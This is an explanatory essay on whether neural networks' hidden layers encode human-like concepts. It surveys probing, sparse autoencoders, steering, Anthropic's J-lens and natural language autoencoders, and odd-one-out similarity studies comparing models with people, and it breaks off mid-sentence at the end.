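# Can the Hidden Layers of Neural Networks Be Read as Human-like Concepts, and Can Those Concepts Be Translated by Analogy?

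## What would count as a concept inside a neural network?

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through a long series of simple calculations. These calculations are not written by hand but adjusted during training, example by example, until most outputs are correct. In the process, the network develops internal patterns that respond to things its builders never specified, such as fur, wheels or the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of trained networks, often call these patterns concepts.

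That is a large claim. If it holds, we can ask whether a network's concepts agree with people's, and whether networks trained separately by different teams end up with the same ones. We can also ask whether one system's concepts translate into another's by analogy, which pairs items that play the same role. For example, a glove corresponds to a sock because a glove covers a hand as a sock covers a foot. The claim and these questions all depend on what counts as a concept.

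### Hidden layers and activation vectors

A neural network consists of small units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a function that typically suppresses weak totals. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the correct answer and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error.

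Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, gives the usual account of what the layers of a network learn when it is trained to classify pictures of cats, dogs and cows. The first layers respond to colours and textures, the middle layers to fur and to body parts such as eyes and ears, and the last layer to whole animals. Eyes and ears are emergent concepts: the training labels name only the animals, but the network learns to distinguish these parts because doing so helps it tell the animals apart.

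For any one input, each neuron in a layer produces one number, and together these numbers form the layer's activation vector. In a layer of a thousand neurons, they can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a thousand-dimensional representation space. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), certain directions in this space correspond to properties of the input, such as furriness. Inputs that involve cats score high on furriness, pointed ears and many other properties, so their points lie close together and form a "cat" region. A feature is any property that the network encodes internally, whether or not people have a word for it.

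"Near" can refer to distance or to angle. In a two-neuron layer, the distance between two points *a* and *b* is √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)²). Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between the vectors *a* and *b*. It is (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) divided by the product of the vectors' lengths, and it equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

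Suppose a dim photograph of a dog produces the vector (4, 3), a sharp photograph of the same dog produces (8, 6), and a photograph of a cat produces (3, 4). The vectors' lengths are 5, 10 and 5. The two dog photographs have a cosine of (32 + 18)/50 = 1 and a distance of 5. The dim dog and the cat have a cosine of (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96 and a distance of about 1.4. The dim dog is therefore most similar to the sharp dog by cosine, but to the cat by distance. Cosine is the better choice when a vector's length reflects only how strongly an input drives the layer, and distance is better when the length itself carries information. The same formulas work for thousands of neurons, with more terms.

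### What people mean by a concept

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes concepts as the building blocks of thoughts and notes that there is little agreement beyond that. Some philosophers treat a concept as an ability, so that having the concept CAT means being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. In prototype theory, something belongs to a concept if it has enough of the properties associated with it, which would explain why people rate apples as more typical fruit than plums and classify them as fruit more quickly.

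People do not always classify things by resemblance. If a surgeon altered a dog to look like a raccoon, most people, including children, would say it was still a dog. Such judgements support the view that a concept gets its content from its role in a body of beliefs, in this case beliefs about what makes an animal a dog. Concepts also combine, so anyone who has the concepts PET and FISH can think about pet fish. Some philosophers doubt that a single kind of thing can fill all these roles, and a few would drop the term "concept" altogether.

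How much we require for something to count as a concept is partly a choice. In The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, a philosopher replying to critics contrasts a narrow notion, which perhaps requires only the capacity for general-purpose combination, with a richer one that also requires the other abilities that make powerful inference possible. Young children, computational systems and perhaps some animals would have concepts in the narrow sense. So the dispute over whether networks have concepts is partly about what the word means. Experiments are needed to find out which of the listed abilities a given network has.

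### Relations and grounding

Something must make a concept the concept of dogs rather than wolves or leads. *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems* (Goldstone and Rogosky, 2002) describes two main answers. On the "external grounding" account, DOG gets its meaning from its causal connection to dogs in the world, usually through the senses. On the "conceptual web" account, DOG gets its meaning from its relations to CAT, DOMESTICATED, LOYAL and other concepts, which depend in turn on further concepts, including DOG. The linguist Ferdinand de Saussure gave the example of "mutton", which does not cover living sheep because "sheep" does, or cooked pig because "pork" does. If "mutton" disappeared, words with related meanings would divide its meaning between them.

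The web account has drawn heavy criticism. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how anyone could learn Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, in which every definition leads only to more definitions. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a twin earth where a liquid looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. He argued that two people with identical inner states, one on each planet, would mean different things by "water". Philosophers also dispute whether the web account allows two people to share any concept if their webs differ even slightly. Goldstone and Rogosky conclude that the two accounts are compatible and strengthen each other.

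How we define meaning matters a great deal for language models, which learn by predicting text. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the common charge that such models merely parrot text assumes that meaning is reference to the world. If a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words, a model trained only on text has access to the right material for learning it. The overview also cautions that two models can have similar internal geometries without being sensitive to the same property of the input.

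### The argument from performance

Many people arrive at shared concepts by a shorter route, from what networks can do. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, reconstructs their reasoning in four steps:

1. Networks now carry out tasks that once required a person, such as sorting videos by their content or writing fluent prose.
2. People use concepts to carry out such tasks.
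3. To do the same tasks, networks must have developed the same concepts.
4. The networks store these concepts in identifiable parts, on a common version of the view in single neurons.

Freiesleben grants that networks perform well but notes that they can succeed through shortcuts, as when one classifier told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. He leaves aside how people store and process concepts. The inference fails at the third step because training rewards a good estimate of how probable each label is given the input, P(Y | X), and a network can reach the same estimate in many different ways. A network that separates sweaters from shoes might use their shape, which defines them, or laces and pleats, which people also use as cues. It might instead use a fine texture that is typical of sweaters but that people ignore, or background colours that happen to differ in this one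 collection of pictures.

The evidence on which route networks take is mixed. Engineers routinely adapt a network trained for one task to another with little new data, which would fail if the network had learned only the quirks of its first dataset. But networks also make absurd errors on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to cause such errors. In the best-known case, noise too faint for people to see changes a classifier's label from "panda" to "gibbon". Freiesleben infers that networks learn some concepts that people use and some that people do not. The panda case supports only the second part of this claim, because it shows that the classifier relied on something invisible to people but does not show what else it relied on.

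A defender could answer that harder tasks can be solved in fewer ways. Beckmann and Queloz make a similar argument about language models. The text used to train a model describes the Golden Gate Bridge in countless ways and in many languages, and the model predicts the following words better if it connects all these descriptions to one internal feature. But training doesn't push a model to learn a distinction that never improves its predictions, however much that distinction matters to people, and Beckmann and Queloz accept that some features will match no human concept.

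Two networks can give the same output for every possible input and still be organised very differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that each draw the same picture of a skull, computing the colour of every pixel from its position. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The second has the same architecture but was trained from random weights to copy that picture. In the bred network, the skull's left–right symmetry appears in early layers, and changing certain single weights alters the mouth or makes the skull wink. In the trained copy, symmetry appears only at the output, and changing a weight smears the picture. This is one toy domain, and it does not show that large models are as disordered as the trained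 copy.

The fourth step fares worst. In a project to match neurons with labelled regions of pictures, the best example overlapped with its human label by only about 30 per cent, Freiesleben notes, and in one network up to 37 units corresponded to "airplane". Removing units reduced performance on the affected class by about 8 per cent on average, though by 50 per cent in one extreme case. These results count against the idea that single neurons store concepts, but they do not bear on whether a concept corresponds to a direction across many neurons.

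A stronger defence of shared concepts measures a network's internal representations instead of inferring concepts from its performance. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) describes an experiment in which language models predicted the terms that matched given descriptions, and it relates the resulting vectors to human brain activity. It concludes that language prediction alone can produce human-like conceptual representations. Whether these representations should be called human-like depends on what such measurements are required to show.

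### Four tests

One can break the question "does the network have this concept?" into four:

1. Readable: can a simple classifier recover the concept from the activation vectors?
2. Used: does altering that part of the activations change what the network does?
3. Reused: does the same internal pattern do the same work in new settings?
4. Matched: does it cover the same cases as the human concept, and bear the same relations to other concepts?

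Readability has to mean more than the presence of information. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) observes that, in the loosest sense of "represents", a person's heart rate represents their excitement. The signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but extracting it takes elaborate further processing. Researchers therefore ask whether a probe, a simple classifier trained on activation vectors, can detect a given property.

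A successful probe does not show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. For example, Baker and colleagues cite networks trained only to name an object's category, yet a linear classifier can read the object's pose from their middle layers. Freiesleben therefore sets two conditions for representation: the relevant part of the model must become active for instances of the concept, and removing or manipulating that part must change the concept's role in the prediction. Researchers can test the second condition by steering, which means adding to the activations and observing the output. Beckmann and Queloz describe a case in which Anthropic's researchers held Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

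Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give to use in a single task. Harding ties each attribution of a representation to a particular task. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects that this makes the attributions much less general. Generality matters for human concepts. A child who has learned addition can solve sums she has never seen. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in three trials out of three, but got the same sum wrong in all three trials when the items were chickens, ducks and geese. Six trials on an old model are weak evidence, but they illustrate what failing the reuse test looks like.

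The last test uses a distinction Räz takes from Gottlob Frege between a concept's extension, the things that fall under it, and its meaning, which includes inferences such as that a cat is an animal. A network's concept matches a human one only if the two agree in both extension and meaning. Concepts that agree on a set of examples can still differ in meaning. Räz remarks that where people see an airplane, a network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars, and in a collection of ordinary photographs the two could pick out the same pictures. Putnam's twin earth shows that concepts can also have the same relations to other concepts but apply to different things.

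Some philosophers would also require that a pattern can be wrong. If a pattern responds both to faces and to electrical outlets that resemble faces, one could say that it correctly represents "face or outlet", and then it could never be wrong. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a network that comes close to implementing a certain algorithm but treats two different inputs as the same. The network can naturally be said to misrepresent them, which helps explain its wrong answer. Yetman leaves error off his list because he thinks representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing. Under the matching test, a pattern is wrong when it departs from human usage, but it might also be wrong when it fails to do what training shaped it to do.

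### A "dog" detector

A researcher studying a network that sorts photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes might collect its activation vectors for a thousand pictures, half of them with dogs, and find a direction that separates the dog pictures from the rest with 95% accuracy. She could then label that direction "dog" and read the concept from the network's activations, at least for these pictures.

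Next she removes that direction from the activations, and the network sorts the scenes exactly as before, because it was relying on sky and daylight. She then tries the direction on drawings of dogs and on photographs of dogs asleep on sofas, and it does no better than chance. Nearly all the dogs in her collection were on leads in parks. The direction responds to a cat on a lead and misses a greyhound in a kitchen, so it covers the wrong cases. Its relations to other directions are also wrong. The directions most similar to it respond to lawns and benches, whereas a person would put DOG close to WOLF and under ANIMAL.

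With more varied pictures and a network whose task involved animals, she might find a direction that the network uses and that picks out dogs in any pose, place or style of drawing. The dog that a surgeon has made to look like a raccoon would still be a problem. People still call it a dog because of what they believe about animals, but a detector that relies only on looks would classify it as a raccoon.

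## How are concepts found in hidden layers, and when can the label be trusted?

The researcher with the "dog" detector started from a word and searched the network for a matching direction. With other methods, researchers first isolate a pattern inside the network and then look for a word that fits it. Either way, someone attaches a human label to a set of numbers, and the label can be wrong even if the pattern is real.

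### Matching single neurons to parts of pictures

Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, tests one neuron at a time. It works on convolutional networks, which process images. A neuron in such a network repeats the same calculation at every position in the picture, so its responses form a map. The method has four steps:

1. Show the network a large collection of pictures whose regions carry labels such as "tree" or "airplane".
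2. For each neuron, mark the parts of each picture where it responds most strongly.
3. Divide the area that the marked part and a labelled region share by the total area they cover together.
4. Give the neuron the label with the highest overlap, provided it passes a minimum.

If a neuron marks 100 pixels, an airplane covers 120 and they share 60, the overlap is 60 of the 160 pixels in their combined area, or 37.5 per cent. Räz recounts that Bau and colleagues found an "airplane" detector in a network trained only to name scenes such as airfields and hangars. Many of the concepts they found helped with several kinds of scene.

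The method can only assign labels from its list. Räz compares this to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument, that the best of a set of explanations may still be false if the set leaves out the true one. A neuron that responds to something people have no word for will get the closest word on the list.

Feature visualization, a method from Olah and colleagues, does not need the list. An algorithm adjusts the pixels of an artificial image until a chosen neuron responds as strongly as possible, and a person then looks at the result. One such study traced how a network builds a car detector from detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies. But the images depend on extra constraints that make them look natural, and some have no recognisable meaning.

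### Why one neuron often serves several features

Some neurons respond strongly to things that seem unrelated. Goh and colleagues found one that responded to both cats and cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a layer stores more features than it has neurons.

A layer with two neurons has room for only two directions at right angles. Suppose it stores three features, fur, wheels and lettering, along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, we multiply the activation vector by the feature's direction, number by number, and add the results. When only fur is present, the activation vector is (1, 0), so fur scores 1 and the other two score −0.5, which the network can treat as zero. We can recover all three features this way, although the first neuron's value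 changes with each of them.

Features interfere with each other when they occur together. When fur and wheels are both present, their vectors add up to (0.5, 0.87), and each feature scores only 0.5. The arrangement therefore works best for features that rarely occur together. If networks do store features this way, it makes more sense to look for directions across many neurons than to label neurons one by one.

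### Starting from labelled examples

Training a probe requires two sets of inputs, one with a given property and one without it. The researcher records the activation vector *h* for each input and fits a weight vector *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·h + b* is positive for the first set and negative for the second. She then measures the probe's accuracy on inputs not used in the fitting.

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), published by Kim and colleagues in 2018, also links concepts to the network's output. To find out whether stripes matter to a "zebra" classification, a user collects pictures of stripes and random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate their activations. The concept activation vector is the direction at right angles to the boundary between the two groups. For each zebra picture, the user calculates whether a small step along this vector would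 raise the network's "zebra" score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which it would. Räz reports that Kim and colleagues could read colours and shapes accurately from early layers, while more complex concepts such as gender were easier to read from later ones.

The simplest method is difference in means. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the example of finding a direction for truthfulness by averaging the activations for several true statements and subtracting the average for similar false ones.

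Suppose a layer has two neurons. Two honest texts produce the vectors (2, 1) and (4, 1), and two dishonest ones produce (1, 1) and (1, 3). The averages are (3, 1) and (1, 2), so the direction is (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1). A text at (*x*, *y*) then scores 2*x* − *y*. The honest average scores 5 and the dishonest average scores 0, so the midpoint is 2.5. A new text at (3, 0) scores 6, which is above the midpoint, so the method classifies it as honest.

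As with the dogs on leads, the examples may share something besides the label. If both honest texts were formal and both dishonest ones chatty, the same calculation would give a "formality" direction. More varied examples, such as formal lies and chatty confessions, help with this problem. All these methods also find only what the user asked about, as defined by the examples the user supplied, and they assume that a flat boundary or a straight direction captures the property.

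### Finding features without labels

Sparse autoencoders remove the need to choose a concept in advance. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues used one in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the kind of network behind today's language models.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to copy activation vectors by way of a long list of features. It first computes how strongly each feature is present, *f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Then it rebuilds the activation vector as *ĥ* = *W*_d *f* + *b*_d, in which each column of *W*_d is the direction of one feature. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

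L = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ|*fᵢ*|

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second, known as the L1 penalty, adds up the strengths of all active features, and λ sets how much they cost. (Designers also limit the length of the columns, because the network could otherwise avoid the penalty by pairing tiny strengths with very long directions.)

Suppose two features with strengths 2 and 1 reproduce a vector with an error of 0.5, while six features of strength 1 reproduce it with an error of 0.1. With λ = 0.2, the losses are 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 and 0.1 + 1.2 = 1.3, so training favours the shorter description. With λ = 0.1, they are 0.8 and 0.7, so training favours the longer one. The designer's choice of λ therefore affects which features are learned. The length of the feature list does too, because a longer list tends to split broad features into narrower ones. A newer variant, TopK, drops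 the penalty and keeps only the *k* strongest features for each input.

The features are numbered directions without names. To name a feature, researchers usually collect the passages that activate it most strongly and ask a language model what the passages have in common. The label fits those passages, but they may not be representative of everything the feature responds to.

Feature labels can each be reasonable and still miss the concept that the features represent together. Researchers at Goodfire found a curved surface in a language model's representation space that arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" at one end through "car" to "wire" at the other. A sparse autoencoder divided this surface among 23 features, whose automatic labels include words beginning with "Hor", party names in legal opinions and descriptions of the sides of triangles. None of the labels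 mentions rhyme. This is a single example from a company developing alternative methods, though in the same post the researchers call sparse autoencoders valuable for breaking down a model at scale.

### Do the features belong to the network?

If a sparse autoencoder discovered the features a network really uses, training it twice should give roughly the same list of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data, varying only the random starting weights. When they trained an autoencoder with 131,000 features on a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features were shared across runs. Autoencoders with the L1 penalty were more stable than TopK ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the lists are useful ways of dividing up activations rather than complete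 inventories of what the model uses.

A harsher test builds artificial data from known features, so that the right answer is available. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, even though their copies explained about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. On real language models, they compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed either the feature directions or the activation patterns to random values:

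| Measure | Ordinary autoencoder | Partly random version |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting properties from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing the output by editing features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A sensible-looking label is weak evidence that a feature is meaningful, because partly random features get labels that are almost as good. The ordinary features may still be meaningful, but the comparison shows that we can't use the usual scores to determine whether they are.

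The most detailed defence concerns the differences between training runs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in similar form in another run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of wording, but they were not pure noise. If a network stores some information in a plane, many pairs of axes describe that plane equally well, and each run can produce a different pair.

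This is a good answer to Paulo and Belrose, and it suggests training several autoencoders and trusting the features that recur. It answers Korznikov and colleagues less well, because two runs can share the same mistake. Many researchers still use autoencoders despite these criticisms, and the June 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, an informal bulletin from one of the main groups in the field, describes them as a valuable tool.

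### Steering and removal

Steering and removal test whether the network uses what a label names. In the honesty example, the researcher would steer by adding the direction (2, −1) to a text's activations. This moves the dishonest text from (1, 1) to (3, 0) and raises its score from 1 to 6. The researcher would then run the remaining layers and check whether the model's answer becomes more honest, using a random vector of the same length as a control. Only a change in the answer would be evidence, because the score's definition guarantees that the score will rise.

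Removal subtracts the component of a vector *h* along the direction *d*, giving *h* − (*h·d*/‖*d*‖²)*d*. For the text at (3, 0), the result is (3, 0) − (6/5)(2, −1) = (0.6, 1.2), which has a score of 0. But 0 is also the average score of the dishonest texts, so the researcher may have inserted dishonesty when she meant only to remove honesty. A more neutral edit would move the text to (1.6, 0.7), where its score is 2.5, the midpoint.

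Averages of this kind can change what a large language model writes. In *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) averaged the activity of many neurons over inputs with the same label. When they induced this average pattern in a language model, its text shifted towards the associated concept.

Steering can also fail because a concept does not lie along a straight line. Goodfire trained a small network to predict the next image of a car in a valley, and found that the car's positions formed a curve in representation space. Moving activations along the curve moved the predicted car smoothly over the hill. Moving them in a straight line between two positions produced garbled images and sometimes made the car jump. A researcher who had tried only straight lines might have wrongly concluded that the network didn't represent position.

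A successful steering experiment shows that a direction can influence the output, but the network may not rely on that direction in normal operation. Removing the direction is a better test of whether it does. Even this test can miss a direction the network uses, because if the same information is stored in two places, deleting one copy may change nothing.

### Concepts a model can put into words

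In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). The study looked for internal representations that a model can put into words. In it, one concept is readable in four tasks but affects the answer in only some of them. The study's method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, has three steps.

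First, they measure how a small change to the activation vector at one layer alters the final layer, at the current word and at later words. Calculus gives this as a table of rates of change, called a Jacobian. Second, they average these tables over positions and over a thousand prompts, so that what remains is a general tendency and not the effect of one context. With *J* for the average table at a given layer, they finally compute

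lens(*h*) = softmax(*W*ᵤ norm(*J h*))

Here *norm* rescales the vector, *W*ᵤ is the model's table for turning final activations into word scores, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. Each word also has a direction, so the researchers can swap two concepts by exchanging an activation's components along the two words' directions.

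Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step like this one, similar swaps produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

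They also gave Sonnet 4.5 eight short passages whose language was obvious but never named. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" was readable whichever task the model had. The researchers then replaced "Spanish" with "French":

- When the task was to name the language, the answer changed from Spanish to French.
- When the task was to name a famous author in the passage's language, it changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo.
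- When the task was to continue the passage, the model went on writing fluent Spanish.
- When the task was to spot a French sentence inserted into the passage, it still spotted it.

Gurnee and colleagues infer that explicit reports and flexible reasoning depend on these word-like representations, while more automatic processing relies on other representations of the same information. When the model continues a Spanish passage, it uses the fact that the passage is Spanish, but it does not get that fact from the direction the lens reads. Testing the direction only on continuation would therefore make it look useless, while testing it only on naming the language would exaggerate its role.

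Conversely, an empty readout does not show that the information is absent. When the model continued text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place, yet no numbers appeared in the lens. When asked how long the lines were, it answered correctly, and numbers did appear.

The lens is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single token, a word or part of a word in the model's vocabulary. Its readings in roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. When researchers swapped countries, months, animals and number words in simple factual prompts, the answer expected from the swap ranked first in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. The swaps worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. The word-like part of the activations never accounts for more than 10 per cent of their total variation.

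### Descriptions in whole sentences

A ranked list of words can't express "the user is probably not a native speaker". *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced natural language autoencoders, which produce whole paragraphs. One language model, the verbalizer, receives a single activation vector and writes a description. A second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training rewards both for reducing the squared error ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² between the original and rebuilt vectors, as in a sparse autoencoder, but with English text instead of a list of features.

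The researchers first train both models on summaries written by Claude, after which the rebuilt vectors explain 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in the originals. Further training raises this to 60 to 80 per cent. Researchers can also use the descriptions to steer a model. In one test, Claude was completing a rhyme that would naturally end in "rabbit", and the researchers edited the description of its activations to mention a mouse. They rebuilt a vector from each version of the description and steered Claude with the difference between the two vectors. Claude's ending changed to fit the edited description in roughly half the attempts.

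The training objective does not require the descriptions to be true, and many of their details are false. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. Depending on the model, the source text contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93 per cent of the claims in the descriptions. Yet a second language model that saw only the descriptions answered multiple-choice questions about features of the text such as topic, sentiment and tense with 79 to 86 per cent accuracy.

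Both results are possible because the descriptions tend to get the theme right and invent the details. One source text gave a singer's stage name and then his real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly identified the topic as someone's real name, but gave three wrong names. The error rate also measures whether the text supports a description, so if a model had inferred something the text did not state, a correct description of that inference would count as unsupported.

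Studies disagree on whether training makes the problem worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues retrained the method on three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final phase of training that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. The descriptions became substantially more accurate but less sensitive to concepts the researchers had injected. A longer phase made them vague.

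Critics object that reconstruction is the wrong goal, because a description can be specific enough to identify an activation without explaining what it represents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, although simple probes were better at classifying the same activations. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) raises a related concern that a verbalizer may guess the nearby text and rewrite it instead of describing how the network represents it.

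Bazzani and Mossing found evidence that the descriptions do more than copy the text. They asked the language model Qwen3-8B to judge the age group of bloggers, the period of old books and the native language of essay writers. With almost every wording of the question, it did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the texts. But the verbalizer is itself a trained language model and may have drawn some of the conclusions, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can trace a description back to a particular part of the activation.

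The researchers treat the descriptions as a source of hypotheses and give more weight to themes that recur at several positions in a text. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model produced any, and often before the question contained any plausible hint of it. The researchers suspected faulty training data, and they found questions that had been translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language.

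## Do networks sort things into the categories people use?

Researchers can find a label that fits one direction and still know little about how the network's other concepts are arranged around it. To compare whole systems of concepts, they ask both people and networks, many thousands of times, which things in a set belong together.

### The odd-one-out task

In the odd-one-out task, a participant sees three objects and picks the one least like the others. *VICE* (2022) uses the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. A participant who picks the flamingo has judged the suit and the car to be the most similar pair. Two objects count as similar if people tend to keep them together whatever the third object is.

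Most of these studies use THINGS, a database of pictures of 1,854 everyday objects. That many objects can form about 1.06 billion different triplets, and people have judged about 4.7 million of them, or 0.44 per cent. To estimate the rest, researchers fit a model that gives each object *i* a list of weights *xᵢ*, one for each of a set of dimensions, with no weight below zero. The predicted probability that people keep objects *i* and *j* together, with *k* as the odd one out, is

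P(*i*, *j*) = exp(*xᵢ·xⱼ*) / [exp(*xᵢ·xⱼ*) + exp(*xᵢ·xₖ*) + exp(*xⱼ·xₖ*)]

Suppose there are two dimensions, "artificial" and "animal", and the suit has weights (1, 0), the car (2, 0) and the flamingo (0, 2). The products are 2 for suit and car and 0 for the other two pairs, so the probability that people keep the suit and the car together is 7.39/(7.39 + 1 + 1), or 79 per cent. If the suit is pink, we might add a third dimension, "pink", with weights of 1 for the suit, 2 for the flamingo and 0 for the car. The product for suit and flamingo is then also 2, and the suit has a 47 per cent probability of being paired with the car and the same probability of being paired with the flamingo.

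The algorithm learns the dimensions from the observed choices. It gives each object random weights on, say, 100 dimensions, then adjusts the weights to make those choices as probable as possible. An L1 penalty, like the one in a sparse autoencoder, pushes most weights to zero, and the researchers drop any dimension on which no object has a substantial weight. They name each remaining dimension by looking at the objects with the highest weights on it. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists the 66 dimensions fitted to human choices, which include "metallic or artificial", "food-related", "red" and "long or thin".

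These names could be wrong, just like the names of sparse autoencoder features. But the dimensions predict more than the choices used to fit them. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) found that an earlier set of 49 dimensions also predicted people's judgments of how typical an object is of its category.

### Dimensions from language models' answers

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from each of two models that are now several generations old. ChatGPT-3.5 received the objects' names with short descriptions, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received pictures of the objects. The researchers measured only the models' answers, because they had no access to the hidden layers. They fitted dimensions to each model's choices and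 kept 66, to match the human set.

Thirty-one of ChatGPT's 66 dimensions, and 42 of Gemini's, had a correlation above 0.4 with some human dimension. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.) That is a fairly low threshold, since two dimensions with a correlation of 0.4 share only 16 per cent of their variation. Broad categories matched better. Assigning each object to the category with the nearest average vector was correct for 83 per cent of objects with ChatGPT's dimensions, 78 per cent with Gemini's and 87 per cent with people's. Guessing would be correct for about 10 per cent.

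The models' dimensions also included narrow groups, such as vegetables, frozen treats and livestock, while people's choices reflected broader ones, such as food. People also used dimensions for tubular shapes and for the colours red, white and black, which had no clear equivalent in the models. ChatGPT was at a disadvantage on colour because it worked from descriptions of the objects, which might not mention the colour of the one pictured. But Gemini was given the pictures, and its choices still produced no dimension for red or black.

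A model's answers need not reflect how its hidden layers arrange objects. Du and colleagues tested this on two open models by building two tables for each, both giving the similarity between every pair of 48 objects. One table came from the model's answers and the other from the cosines between its activation vectors. The correlation between the tables was 0.55 for the language model Llama 3.1 and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL, which also accepts pictures. Qwen2-VL's answers agreed with people much better than its activations did (0.70 against 0.42). Part of that gap may come from the choice of layer, since the activations came from the part of the model that processes images, before its language layers.

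### Dimensions from hidden layers

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, derived similarity choices directly from the last hidden layer of VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. They recorded the layer's activation vectors for 24,102 pictures of the THINGS objects. For each of 20 million triplets, they multiplied the vectors pair by pair and treated the pair with the largest product as the network's choice of the most similar two. Fitting these choices produced 70 dimensions, compared with 68 when they applied the same method to human choices.

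Two raters classified each dimension as visual, semantic, mixed or unclear, without knowing whether it came from people or the network. Most human dimensions were semantic, such as "food-related", while the network's were mostly visual or mixed. Four other networks showed the same pattern. It was weaker in CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their captions.

Even dimensions with the same label could cover different cases. On the network's dimension that best matched people's "animal" dimension, some pictures of animals scored very low, while cages and wire mesh scored high. The "dog" detector that responded to leads had the same fault. It would be hard to spot from the network's choices alone, because Mahner and colleagues found that people and the network often chose the same odd one out using different dimensions. They add that people may rely on visual cues when they recognise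 an object at a glance, so the contrast applies to judgements of similarity but perhaps not to recognition.

Language models have the opposite bias. In the experiment from *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, where models matched words to descriptions, the hidden-layer vectors of LLaMA3-70B, a model trained only on text, agreed with several kinds of human judgement:

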